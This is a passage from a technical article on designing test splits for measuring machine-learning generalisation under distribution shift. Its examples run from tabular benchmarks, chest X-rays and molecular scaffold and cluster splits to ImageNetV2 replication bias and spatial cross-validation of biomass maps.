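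Gardner and colleagues tested 19 methods and chose settings by ID validation. ID and OOD accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.81, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. No method consistently beat boosted trees. The methods designed for robustness tended to have smaller drops from ID to OOD accuracy, but only because their ID accuracy was lower. Ranking models by the size of the drop would therefore have favoured these methods even though their OOD accuracy was no higher.

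### Which part of the relation changed

The findings of *TableShift* and WhyShift, two benchmarks from the same year, seem to conflict on whether performance drops on tabular data come mostly from covariate shift or concept shift.

In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the paper behind WhyShift, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models on one population and applied them to another. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of populations. In most of these pairs, over half of the fall came from a changed relation between inputs and target, though the paper gives the share of pairs as 87.2% in one place and 80% in another. A later revision, with 8 datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, reaches the same conclusion and finds that robust training methods did no better than ordinary ones.

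Dividing a drop in this way takes some care, because the two populations contain different people. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a method that compares them on inputs common to both. Let P be the training population and Q the test population, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be a model's average loss at input x when the targets follow the relation in P or in Q. Let S be a distribution over inputs that occur in both. The drop is then the sum of three parts:

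E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The middle part is due to the changed relation, since the inputs are the same on both sides of the subtraction. The outer two parts are due to changed inputs. In the 1,000-case example, suppose the first feature is the only input. Each of its values is as common in the selected data as in the population, so the outer parts are zero and the changed relation accounts for the whole fall from 90% to 50%.

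If the inputs have changed, reweighting the existing cases or collecting more of the rare ones may be enough. If the relation between inputs and target has changed, the designer needs targets from the new population or a variable that explains the difference. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model trained on Californians lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico. Adding one feature reduced the drop to 2.1 points, so here too the type of shift depended on what the input included.

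Gardner and colleagues, on the other hand, suggest that changed inputs may explain most of the loss that ID accuracy and target frequency don't. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.99 between changes in the inputs and changes in the models' predictions, and they call the finding exploratory. The correlation can't settle the matter, because a fixed model computes its predictions from the inputs alone, so the distribution of predictions changes only when the inputs change, whatever happens to the targets. Wang and colleagues' results are more direct, but they cover only pairs with large drops and a small number of datasets.

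Newer work on tabular data has moved towards other ways of splitting. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) contrasts *TableShift* with TabReD, a benchmark whose makers argue that all tabular data belong to some point in time and that designers should split them by date. Splitting by date suits a bank or a shop, which trains models on past customers to make predictions about future ones.

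In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) split 40 regression datasets by input values rather than by source label. They removed connected regions of the input space, trained models on the remaining data and tested them inside the gaps, which a search procedure made progressively harder. A model built from smooth curves for single variables and pairs of variables lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a widely used form of boosted trees (p = 0.006). This result applies to missing regions where the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. It is not evidence that smooth models would lose less accuracy at a new hospital, or under the changed relations that Wang and colleagues found.

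### Two failures in chest X-rays

Medicine supplies two well-known cases of models that learned how patients had come into the data. They need different tests.

Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, found that networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common in images from one system than from another, so the source was a good predictor of the disease. A network trained on images from both systems did worse on images from a third.

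A hypothetical calculation shows why an ordinary test would miss this. Suppose two hospitals contribute 1,000 X-rays each, and 40% of the first hospital's patients have pneumonia but only 2% of the second's. A model that recognises only the hospital gives every image from the first the same score, and every image from the second a lower one. The usual metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. The model's AUC is 0.79 over all 2,000 images, but within each hospital it is 0.5, the same as guessing.

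To expose the shortcut, the test set therefore needs to record the hospital of every image and include enough sick and healthy patients at each hospital to compute its AUC separately. Images from a hospital outside the training data test whether the model works elsewhere. The designer can also resample the training data so that pneumonia is equally common at each hospital, and see whether the model's advantage on the pooled test disappears. Hospitals may use the label "pneumonia" differently, so it helps to check later test results or patients' records to see whether the labels mean the same thing.

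The second case concerns pneumothorax, a collection of air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) found that many of the positive images in a large public dataset showed patients who already had a drain. A model did much better on these patients than on the untreated patients without one, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

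Splitting by hospital would probably not reveal this failure, because doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains. If 80% of the positive images at both the old and new hospitals show a drain, a model that finds 95% of those cases and half of the cases without a drain will find 86% overall at each hospital. The test set needs a label for the drain, which someone with medical training must add by looking at the images. The most informative groups are patients with pneumothorax and no drain, and patients who still have a drain after the air has gone.

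Follow-up matters more here. The relevant X-rays were taken before treatment, so the designer needs the dates of the image and the procedure. A small untreated pneumothorax is easy to overlook, but a later scan or treatment can confirm which early images were truly positive. A test based only on the first reading would leave out some of the hardest cases.

### Limits of a source label

Because hospitals differ in several ways at once, a low score at a new site rarely has a single explanation. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work which suggests that staining accounts for most of the variation between hospitals in data like Camelyon17, but splitting by hospital can't confirm this. A benchmark designer could test it by staining sections of the same tissue with two hospitals' methods, or by comparing only sites that share a scanner. Either restriction would make the cause of a low score easier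 to identify, but would also make the test less like deployment.

The number of sites limits precision more than the number of cases does. Suppose a model's true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of τ, and the test has m hospitals chosen at random and N independent cases in equal shares. The standard error of the average accuracy p, as an estimate for hospitals in general, is approximately

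√(τ²/m + p(1 − p)/N)

With one hospital, 10,000 cases, an accuracy of 80% and τ = 8 points, the second term alone would give an error of 0.4 points, but the total error is 8 points. More cases from that hospital would hardly change it. With 48 hospitals and the same total number of cases, the error falls to about 1.2 points. Camelyon17 also has only one test hospital, and repeating the training doesn't reduce the resulting error. The standard deviation in accuracy across its ten ERM runs was 6.4 points, which reflects variation between training runs and excludes differences between hospitals.

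When there are few sites, the designer can use each one in turn as the test set and report all the scores. Koh and colleagues did something similar for the wealth predictions, dividing the data in five different ways, because those models were quick to train. Repeating the training may take too much computation for larger models. If only one hospital is used for testing, developers can easily fit their methods to its peculiarities.

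The most serious limit is that the source label may not correspond to how people were selected into the data. If the bank described earlier trains a model on some branches and tests it on others, both sets contain only approved borrowers, so the test can't measure how the model performs on applicants whom the loan officers turned away. Similarly, every hospital's X-rays show only patients whom a doctor decided to examine. A split by source can test whether a model still works when moved between places that select people differently, but it can't test the effect of selection that all the places share.

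## Splitting scientific data by similarity

Chemists who find a promising compound usually make many variants of it, so chemical databases contain many families of similar compounds. A random split puts members of the same family in both the training and test sets. A model can then predict the properties of many test compounds from near-copies in the training set, a problem known as leakage. Its test score measures accuracy on new variants of known compounds and may be far too high for new kinds of compound.

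The families of similar molecules in a dataset result from how the molecules were chosen for testing. Wallach and Heifets (2017), in *Most Ligand-Based Classification Benchmarks Reward Memorization Rather than Generalization*, list reasons for testing a molecule that are unrelated to covering the range of possible molecules. It may be cheap, easy to make, already in the company's collection or similar to the current best compound. Unlike X-rays labelled by hospital, molecules seldom come with a family label, so the benchmark designer has to infer their families from their structures.

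### Describing the cases and holding some out

Any split of this kind needs two functions, which Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) set out in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, a benchmark for predicting how traffic will move. A characterisation function c describes each case, for example with a number or a position on a map of similar cases. A splitting function f uses these descriptions to select which cases to hold out. Changing c changes the kind of shift without requiring new data.

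Navarro and colleagues split about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes in three ways, each time holding out about 15% for the test. The last two columns give the rise in error from validation to test, where error is the distance between the true end point and the closest of six predicted ones. The simple model uses only the car's own past movement, while the other four also take the road map and other road users as input.

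| Benchmark | What c measures | What f holds out | Simple model | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackgroundAgents | Number of road users irrelevant to the car | Scenes with the most, after deleting those road users | +12% | +21% to +27% |
| EgoSafeShift | Danger to the car | The most dangerous scenes | +3% | +8% to +21% |
| Environments | Shape of the road network | The most distinct clusters of road layouts | −5% | +8% to +37% |

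With a uniform split, error rose by less than 1% on average. Navarro and colleagues attribute all the differences to the shift, but the test scenes also differ in difficulty, and they trained each model only once per split. The simple model provides a rough check on difficulty. In Environments, the held-out scenes are mostly straight roads and its error fell, so harder scenes probably don't explain why the other models did worse. In BackgroundAgents, its error rose by 12% even though its input excludes other road users, so harder scenes probably explain some of the other models' rise in error there.

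### Three ways to split molecules

For molecules, c is usually a fingerprint, a list of the small groups of atoms that a molecule contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of groups on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. It is 1 for identical fingerprints and 0 for fingerprints with no groups in common.

A scaffold split doesn't use this number. Its steps are:

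1. Remove the side chains from each molecule, leaving the rings and the links between them. This is the Bemis–Murcko scaffold.
2. Put molecules with the same scaffold in one group.
3. Assign whole groups to the training, validation and test sets until each set is full.

The order in which the third step assigns groups affects which molecules end up in the test set. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) follows a common convention and assigns the largest groups to training first. As a result, each of its 3,206 test molecules has a scaffold that no other molecule shares. *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) instead shuffles the groups and repeats the split 200 times, which shows how much the score depends on the split. *Scaffold-Aware Generative Augmentation and Reranking for Enhanced Virtual Screening* (2025)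 assigns any scaffold with more than 10% of the data to training. Molecules without rings need separate treatment, because they all have the same empty scaffold however different they are.

A cluster split uses the similarities directly:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of molecules.
2. Link each pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and treat all molecules connected by links as one cluster.
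3. Assign whole clusters to the sets.

Single-linkage clustering guarantees that no two molecules more similar than the threshold end up on opposite sides of the train-test split. But it can group very different molecules through a chain of similar ones, and one cluster may take up much of the dataset. Other clustering methods avoid long chains but lose the guarantee.

In a similarity-threshold split, the designer starts from the test set:

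1. Choose the test molecules.
2. Compute the similarity of each training molecule to each test molecule.
3. Delete every training molecule that is too similar to any test molecule.

The test set stays as designed, but the training set shrinks. Wallach and Heifets also object to fixed thresholds in general. A model that copies the label of the nearest training molecule can be right even if that molecule is far away, as long as molecules with the other label are farther away.

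### A six-compound example

Suppose a dataset contains three families of two compounds each. The last column gives a measured activity.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.2 |
| B1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.0 |
| B2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.7 |
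| C1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| C2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 | 5.1 |

A1 and A2 have the same scaffold. B1 and B2 differ by one atom in a ring, so they have different scaffolds, and so do C1 and C2. The "model" is a lookup that predicts the activity of the most similar training compound and averages any ties.

| Split | Training | Test | Average similarity to nearest training compound | Average error of the lookup |
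|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A1, B1, C1, C2 | A2, B2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Scaffold | A1, A2, B1, C1 | B2, C2 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Cluster, threshold 0.5 | A1, A2, C1, C2 | B1, B2 | 0.30 | 1.85 |
| Similarity threshold 0.5 | C1, C2 | A2, B2 | 0.10 | 1.90 |

A random split can choose the two test compounds in 15 ways, and in 12 of them both have a near-copy in the training set. The scaffold split is only a little better. It puts A1 and A2 in training, then fills the two remaining training places from four compounds that each have their own scaffold. Four of the six possible choices separate both B1 from B2 and C1 from C2. The cluster split always keeps each family together. The similarity threshold also prevents leakage, but it deletes half the training set, so some of the extra error in a real study could come from having less data. Deleting the same number of training compounds at random would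 show how much.

### How much harder scaffold splits are

Scaffold splits are often only slightly harder than random splits on real data too. The first two rows below give AUC (higher is better), and the others give root mean squared error (lower is better).

| Prediction task | Random split | Scaffold split |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in 128 laboratory tests (PCBA) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Activity against HIV | 0.854 | 0.832 |
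| Lipophilicity (preference for fat over water) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Solubility in water (ESOL) | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| Energy of dissolving in water (FreeSolv) | 1.70 | 3.11 |

The PCBA figures come from Wallach and Heifets, the HIV figures from *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026), and the rest from *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026).

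A small drop can occur because near-copies still cross the split, as in the example. In the blood–brain barrier study, 843 of the 1,102 scaffolds occur in only one molecule, and a scaffold split can separate such a molecule from similar ones. *Rigorous Evaluation of Large Language Models for Malaria Drug Discovery* (2026) rejects scaffold splits because they don't limit the similarity between training and test molecules. A small drop can also occur because the property generalises across scaffolds. Lipophilicity, for example, depends mostly on small local groups of atoms that occur on many scaffolds. The designer can tell the two causes apart by computing each test molecule's similarity to its nearest training molecule.

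A scaffold split can also change which model looks best, though it barely changed the ranking of methods on HIV activity. In *WelQrate* (2024), the advantage of complex neural networks over simpler models tended to disappear, while a baseline that used descriptors chosen by chemists still performed well.

### Measuring what a lookup can exploit

Wallach and Heifets propose a measure of how far a lookup could solve a benchmark. For two sets of molecules V and T, let H(V, T) be the average, over distance thresholds from 0 to 1, of the share of V that has a neighbour in T within that distance. This is approximately the average similarity of the molecules in V to their nearest neighbours in T. With a for active and i for inactive molecules, the asymmetric validation embedding (AVE) bias is

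AVE bias = [H(test a, training a) − H(test a, training i)] + [H(test i, training i) − H(test i, training a)]

The bias is positive when test molecules resemble training molecules with the same label more than those with the other label. In the paper's illustration, one dataset has a bias of (0.9 − 0.5) + (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8, where each bracket subtracts similarity to the other label from similarity to the same label. A second dataset has the same bias, (0.6 − 0.2) + (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8. The second would pass a similarity threshold of 0.7 because all its similarities are lower than that, but looking up similar training molecules should predict its labels as well as it does for the first.

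Across seven public benchmarks, the squared correlation between this bias and the AUC of random forests (averages of many decision trees) ranged from 0.51 to 0.88. Earlier attempts to remove bias had not eliminated this correlation. The MUV benchmark, for example, spreads active molecules evenly among inactive ones. Its test actives were closer to training inactives than to training actives, but its inactives remained easy to recognise because they resembled one another.

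A test on data from the drug company Merck shows how much information the inactives can carry. Wallach and Heifets trained models for one protein using the active molecules of another, after removing any that resembled the first protein's actives. Random forests reached an average AUC of 0.59, when guessing would have given 0.5. On the most biased pairs of proteins, every method except the lookup could exceed 0.9. Some of the proteins were related, which might explain part of this, but the bias still predicted performance when models were trained on kinases, a large family of enzymes, and tested on other proteins.

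The correlations don't prove that the models merely memorised. AVE bias is high whenever similar molecules tend to have the same activity, and that tendency also makes activity predictable from structure. Wallach and Heifets acknowledge that, given a perfect feature, removing the bias would be neither possible nor desirable. Their program for finding less biased splits uses the labels, so it could overcorrect and produce test actives that resemble training inactives, which would build a misleading association into the benchmark. It seems safer to report the bias and the score of a lookup than to minimise the bias.

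Minimising AVE bias does not guarantee a clean split. The LIT-PCBA benchmark covers 15 proteins, and its molecules were divided using AVE. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (Huang, Knight and Naprienko, 2025) reports 2,491 inactive molecules that appear in both the training and validation sets if one ignores the three-dimensional arrangement of their atoms. For the protein ALDH1, it also reports 323 pairs of active molecules across the split with a similarity of at least 0.6.

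They then ranked the validation molecules by similarity to the nearest training active and scored the ranking by its enrichment factor, the share of actives among the top-ranked 1% divided by their share overall. The lookup's median score over the proteins was 4.15, the same as for two published models of three-dimensional shape. This match is weak evidence because all three medians are the score on one protein, mTORC1, where 4.15 means that one of 24 actives reached the top 1%.

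The averages are more informative. The two models scored 4.66 and 5.21. A lookup scored 2.34 when it compared molecules only with the known ligands (molecules that bind to a protein) that the benchmark supplies as queries, 4.35 with only the training actives, and 5.83 with both. The training actives therefore help a great deal, though scores are very noisy for the five proteins with fewer than ten validation actives. The duplicated inactives probably matter less, since they make up under 0.4% of the validation inactives.

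### Proteins and the molecules that bind to them

When the input is a protein and its ligand, either one can leak information from the training data into the test. PDBbind contains 19,443 such complexes with measured binding strengths, and researchers commonly test models trained on it with CASF2016, a separate set of 285 complexes. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) found close matches in the training data for 49% of the complexes in CASF2016 and an older version of it.

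Their remedy, PDBbind CleanSplit, is a similarity-threshold split. It deletes a training complex if all of the following hold for some test complex:

- The proteins have similar shapes, with a score above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The ligands' Tanimoto similarity plus (1 − r) exceeds 0.8, where r is the distance between the ligands' positions after aligning the proteins.
- The binding strengths are within one unit, which is a factor of ten.

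It also deletes complexes with a nearly identical ligand (Tanimoto above 0.9) and a binding strength within one unit, even if the proteins differ. These rules removed 711 complexes, or 4%. A second stage removed another 1,451 complexes that were redundant within the training data. The table gives errors on CASF2016 in the same units.

| Model | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
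| Average of the five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average of the five complexes with the most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018 | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, the study's own network | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS with all protein information removed | 1.424 | 1.572 |

On the original data, GEMS beat both lookups even with the protein left out of its input, although binding depends on the protein. Pafnucy went from best in the table to worse than GEMS. But the comparison favours GEMS, because Graber and colleagues revised its design after an early version did badly on CleanSplit.

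Under its third condition, CleanSplit keeps near-copies whose binding strength differs by more than one unit, because Graber and colleagues consider such pairs instructive. This selects on both the input and the target, which can create a misleading association. A model that copies the binding strength of a remaining near-copy will be wrong by more than a factor of ten, so part of the rise in error may come from the filter itself. Deleting all near-copies, whatever their binding strength, would show how large that part is.

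Better evidence comes from the 144 test complexes that had no close match even in the original training data. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.483 when trained on PDBbind and 1.367 when trained on CleanSplit. The test cases are the same and CleanSplit is smaller, so removing redundant complexes seems to have improved generalisation.

*Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) had already divided the collection, limiting the similarity of both proteins and ligands. The ligand limit is very loose, allowing a similarity of up to 0.99. The two splits remove different overlaps, so results on one don't replace results on the other. *GRIPHIN*, a later model for predicting binding strength, was tested on both splits and on the original test set.

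### Finding a split by optimisation

A designer can also let a program search for the split with the least leakage. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, compare two definitions of leakage. The first is the average similarity of each test case to its nearest training case, as in the six-compound example. The second, which their program DataSAIL minimises, adds up the similarities of all pairs that the split separates:

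L = Σ sim(x, x′), over all pairs x, x′ in different sets

In the example, L is 2.4 for the random split, 1.4 if B1 and B2 form the test set, and 0.8 if C1 and C2 do. The program would therefore hold out the C family.

Finding the best split exactly is impractical for large datasets, so DataSAIL first groups the cases into clusters and then assigns whole clusters to sets using integer programming, a standard technique for optimising yes-or-no choices. The user chooses the size of each set and can require the same class proportions in each. Without that requirement, the program might put most of one class in the test set when similar cases tend to share a label.

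A low L does not guarantee that near-copies stay together, because in a large dataset the sum comes mostly from weak similarities. Suppose each of 10,000 molecules has a similarity of 0.9 to four relatives and 0.1 to every other molecule. The relatives contribute 3.6 to a molecule's total similarity, and the others contribute 999.5. A random split into 80%, 10% and 10% separates 34% of all pairs. Keeping every family together reduces the share of total similarity that crosses the split only slightly, from 0.340 to about 0.339.

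This affects how to read the 2026 *Addendum* by Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, which scores existing splits with a scaled version of L. The recommended scaffold splits in MoleculeNet, a widely used collection of molecular datasets, score 0.331 for HIV activity and 0.337 for blood–brain barrier penetration, about the same as MoleculeNet's random splits of other datasets. DataSAIL's splits score 0.307 and 0.287. The scores show that scaffold splits barely reduce the total similarity between the sets, but they don't measure how many near-copies are separated by the split, so a designer should also report the nearest-neighbour average.

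DataSAIL can also separate drugs and proteins at the same time, but it then has to discard some of the data. If 20% of the drugs and 20% of the proteins go to the test side, and measurements are evenly spread over all combinations, 64% of the measurements remain for training and 4% for testing. DataSAIL discards the other 32%, which combine a drug from one side with a protein from the other. All the models that Joeres and colleagues tried did worst on this kind of split. A general-purpose program does not always find the cleanest split. PINDER, a dataset of interacting proteins, has its own split, made by using other programs to compare and cluster the proteins' sequences and structures. That split scores 0.007, compared with 0.014 for DataSAIL's, where lower is cleaner.

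### Holding out elements and extreme values

Materials scientists often define a new kind of case by its chemistry. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) left all materials containing a given element out of the training data, then tested models on those materials. They did the same with rows and columns of the periodic table and with types of crystal structure. They found that many of these supposedly out-of-distribution test sets fall inside the region the training data cover.

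Leaving out an element may not make a test out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training data include its close chemical relatives. For example, a designer might leave out every strontium compound but keep calcium and barium compounds with the same crystal structures. A model that describes elements by properties such as size and charge can then estimate values for the strontium compounds by interpolating between the calcium and barium ones. Before calling such a test OOD, the designer should compare the distance from each test material to its nearest training material with the usual distances among training materials, using the same description of the materials as the model.

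*Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) builds distance into the split itself, for predicting how the body handles drugs. It scores each scaffold s by

q(s) = ½ rank(r) + ½ rank(d)

where r is the distance from the scaffold to the middle of the dataset, d is its average distance to the ten nearest scaffolds, and both ranks run from 0 to 1. The scaffolds with the highest scores form the test set. A control split uses the same groups and the same set sizes but assigns the groups by an ordinary scaffold split. Comparing the two separates the effect of distance from that of having a different amount of training data, though remote molecules may also be harder to predict for other reasons.

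Some searches look for molecules with extreme properties rather than unfamiliar structures. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) estimates the distribution of each property and holds out the molecules with the rarest values, mostly those in the two tails. Its ten main tasks use properties computed by quantum-chemical simulation, such as density and heat capacity. Even the best model's average error was three times as high on the held-out molecules as on an in-distribution test. Many models gave S-shaped plots of predicted against true values. They identified molecules as extreme, but their predictions stayed within the range of the training data.

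Because the two tails in such a test are far apart, a model can score well just by identifying which tail each sample belongs to. Suppose the tails are centred on −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a model predicts −3 for every sample in the lower tail and +3 for every sample in the upper. It explains 97% of the variance over both tails together but none within either. Antoniuk and colleagues therefore compute R², the share of variance explained, separately for each tail and average the two.

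Pretraining on large collections of molecules lowered three models' in-distribution errors by 12 to 35% but hardly changed their out-of-distribution (OOD) errors. Tuning another model's settings on the OOD test set cut its error for density by 60%. This figure is optimistic because the test cases guided the choice of settings. Even with this tuning, the model could not predict far beyond its training range for most properties.

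### Matching the split to the search

The strictest split may be a harder test than real use. Joeres and colleagues warn that their splits give overly pessimistic results if the model will work on data similar to its training data. For example, a chemist adjusting a known compound has measurements for similar compounds, so removing those from the training set would make the test harder than the chemist's actual task.

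| Intended search | Suitable split |
|---|---|
| Small changes to a known compound | Some members of each family in training, the rest in the test, without exact duplicates |
| Active compounds of a new structural type | Cluster split, with a check of nearest-neighbour similarity |
| Known drugs for a new protein | Split by protein similarity |
| New drugs for a new protein | Split by both, discarding mixed pairs |
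| Materials containing an element not studied before | Leave out the element, then check whether training data surround the test cases |
| Molecules with record values of a property | Hold out the tails of the property's distribution |

If the laboratory has a list of candidate molecules, the designer can match the split to them more closely. The designer first computes each candidate's similarity to its nearest training molecule. The designer then reports the model's error separately for test molecules in several bands of similarity, and weights each band's error by the share of candidates in that band.

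| Similarity to nearest training molecule | Model's average error | Share of candidates, adjusting a known compound | Share of candidates, searching a new library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 0.4 | 70% | 5% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.8 | 25% | 25% |
| Below 0.4 | 1.3 | 5% | 70% |
| Weighted average | | 0.55 | 1.13 |

The same model is about twice as accurate in the first search as in the second, so neither average should be its only reported score. The calculation assumes that candidates are as hard to predict as test molecules in the same band. The past candidates used to set the shares should include those that chemists rejected. A split by date would miss these because nobody measured them.

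Low error in the top similarity band may also be of little use. Wallach and Heifets point out that a prediction is useful only if it changes which molecules chemists decide to make, and chemists can often guess how a near-copy will behave. Reporting a lookup's error beside the model's in each band would show where the model improves on such a guess.

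## Obtaining a fair test sample from selected data

All the splits described so far draw their test cases from existing data. If selection biased all of that data, it biased the test set too, and the score measures performance on the collected cases rather than on the population the model will be used on. A designer can correct this by collecting new test cases or reweighting the old ones, but either remedy can introduce its own bias, even when applied with great care.

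### ImageNetV2

Researchers had compared image classifiers on the ImageNet photographs for almost ten years, which raised the worry that they had tuned their models to its test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by collecting 10,000 new test images in the same way as the originals. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for images from a similar period, then paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out those that showed the right object. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, and the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

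Tuning to the old test images is an unlikely cause. If it were the cause, the later models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had the most opportunity for tuning. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and the more accurate models lost slightly less than the others.

How Recht and colleagues chose among the candidate images made a large difference. At least ten workers judged each candidate, and its selection frequency is the share of them who picked it as an example of its class. The workers also judged some of the original images, whose selection frequency averaged 0.71. Recht and colleagues then built three test sets from the same candidates.

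| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Most people mean the first set when they refer to ImageNetV2. Its selection frequencies match those of the original images, so the two sets should have been about equally easy. But models were as accurate on the original images as on new images with a selection frequency of about 0.9.

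*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) traced most of the discrepancy to noise in the matching. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would pick an image. Suppose that 90% of workers would pick a clear image and 60% would pick an ambiguous one. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their images, so suppose also that 80% of the originals are clear, compared with 20% of the unfiltered candidate pool. An original image with eight votes out of ten then has an 86% chance of being clear. A candidate with the same eight votes has only a 29% chance, because the pool contains many ambiguous images and some of them get eight votes by luck. Although the two images have the same number of votes, the expected share of workers who would pick them is 86% for the original and 69% for the candidate.

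Asking more workers reduces the bias but never quite removes it. In a simple model that Engstrom and colleagues analyse, the true frequencies follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β in the pool, and α + 1 and β in the original collection. After matching on the votes of n workers, the new test set is a mixture of the two:

n/(n + α + β) · original + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · pool

With α = β = 2, 29% of the matched set is still distributed like the unfiltered pool when there are ten workers per image, and 9% when there are forty.

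Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although the new images had scored slightly higher in the earlier votes. When they repeated the matching with five of the earlier votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts. Correcting for the difference in selection frequency reduced the gap from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 3.6 ± 1.5.

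The figure of 3.6 depends on a statistical model of the true frequencies. Simply reweighting the images by the 40 new votes left a gap of 5.7 points, and a standard bias correction called the jackknife lowered it to 4.6. By all three estimates, more than half of the drop comes from the new images being harder. Most of the drop on ImageNetV2 is therefore not evidence that the models would do worse on new images as easy as the old ones.

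A designer who matches a new test set to an old one on a noisy measurement should measure both sets again afterwards. The designer can't use the original measurements to check the match, because the selection favoured cases whose measurements were too high. Matching patients from two hospitals on a single blood-pressure reading would cause the same problem.

### Maps made from clustered field plots

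Ecologists face a similar problem with maps. They measure a quantity such as forest biomass at field plots, train a model to predict it from satellite and climate data, and apply the model to every cell of a grid covering the region. Most test the map by cross-validation, which divides the plots into parts called folds and tests a model on each fold after training it on the others.

*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of making the folds. The data came from more than 190,000 forest plots in five central African countries, combined into about 60,000 squares one kilometre wide. One test assigned the squares to ten folds at random. The other grouped them into 44 geographical clusters and held out a whole cluster at a time.

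| Test | Variance explained (R²) | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Geographical clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Geographical clusters, always predicting the training mean | – | 82 |

Biomass is correlated between squares up to about 120 km apart, so with random folds nearly every test square has similar neighbours in the training data. Near-copies cause the same leakage in chemical datasets. Ploton and colleagues measured its effect by deleting all training squares within a given radius of each test square. R² was about 0.50 with no deletion, 0.15 at a radius of 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km.

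A model that used only the squares' geographical coordinates did about as well at every radius. The satellite and environmental variables could also predict a square's coordinates with a typical error of about 25 km. The original model probably used these variables to identify places, much as the pneumonia networks identified hospitals.

The problem also affects tests on new measurements taken near the training data. In *Loss of tropical moist broadleaf forest*, a later study of biomass across Africa, the map agreed closely with laser measurements from aircraft (R² = 0.85). The researchers caution that this may overstate the map's accuracy, because the laser data lie close to the training data.

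### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Ploton and colleagues regard squares within the range of correlation as repeats of the training data, so these squares can't serve as independent tests. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reject this view in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, because a map's accuracy is an average over all its cells, including those next to a field plot. A test that excludes cells near field plots leaves out the places where the map is likely to be most accurate.

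They recommend a probability sample, in which every cell has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The average squared error in a simple random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole map. This holds however similar neighbouring cells are, because the randomness comes from how the cells are selected, not from the forest. Test cells may therefore lie next to training cells, as long as they were selected by the random draw.

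Wadoux and colleagues tested this argument by treating an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could compute a model's exact error. They drew 500 training cells in each of three ways, estimated the error by several methods, and repeated the procedure 500 times.

| Layout of training cells | Random folds | Spatial cross-validation | Separate probability sample of 500 cells |
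|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |
| Random | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |
| Clustered | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |

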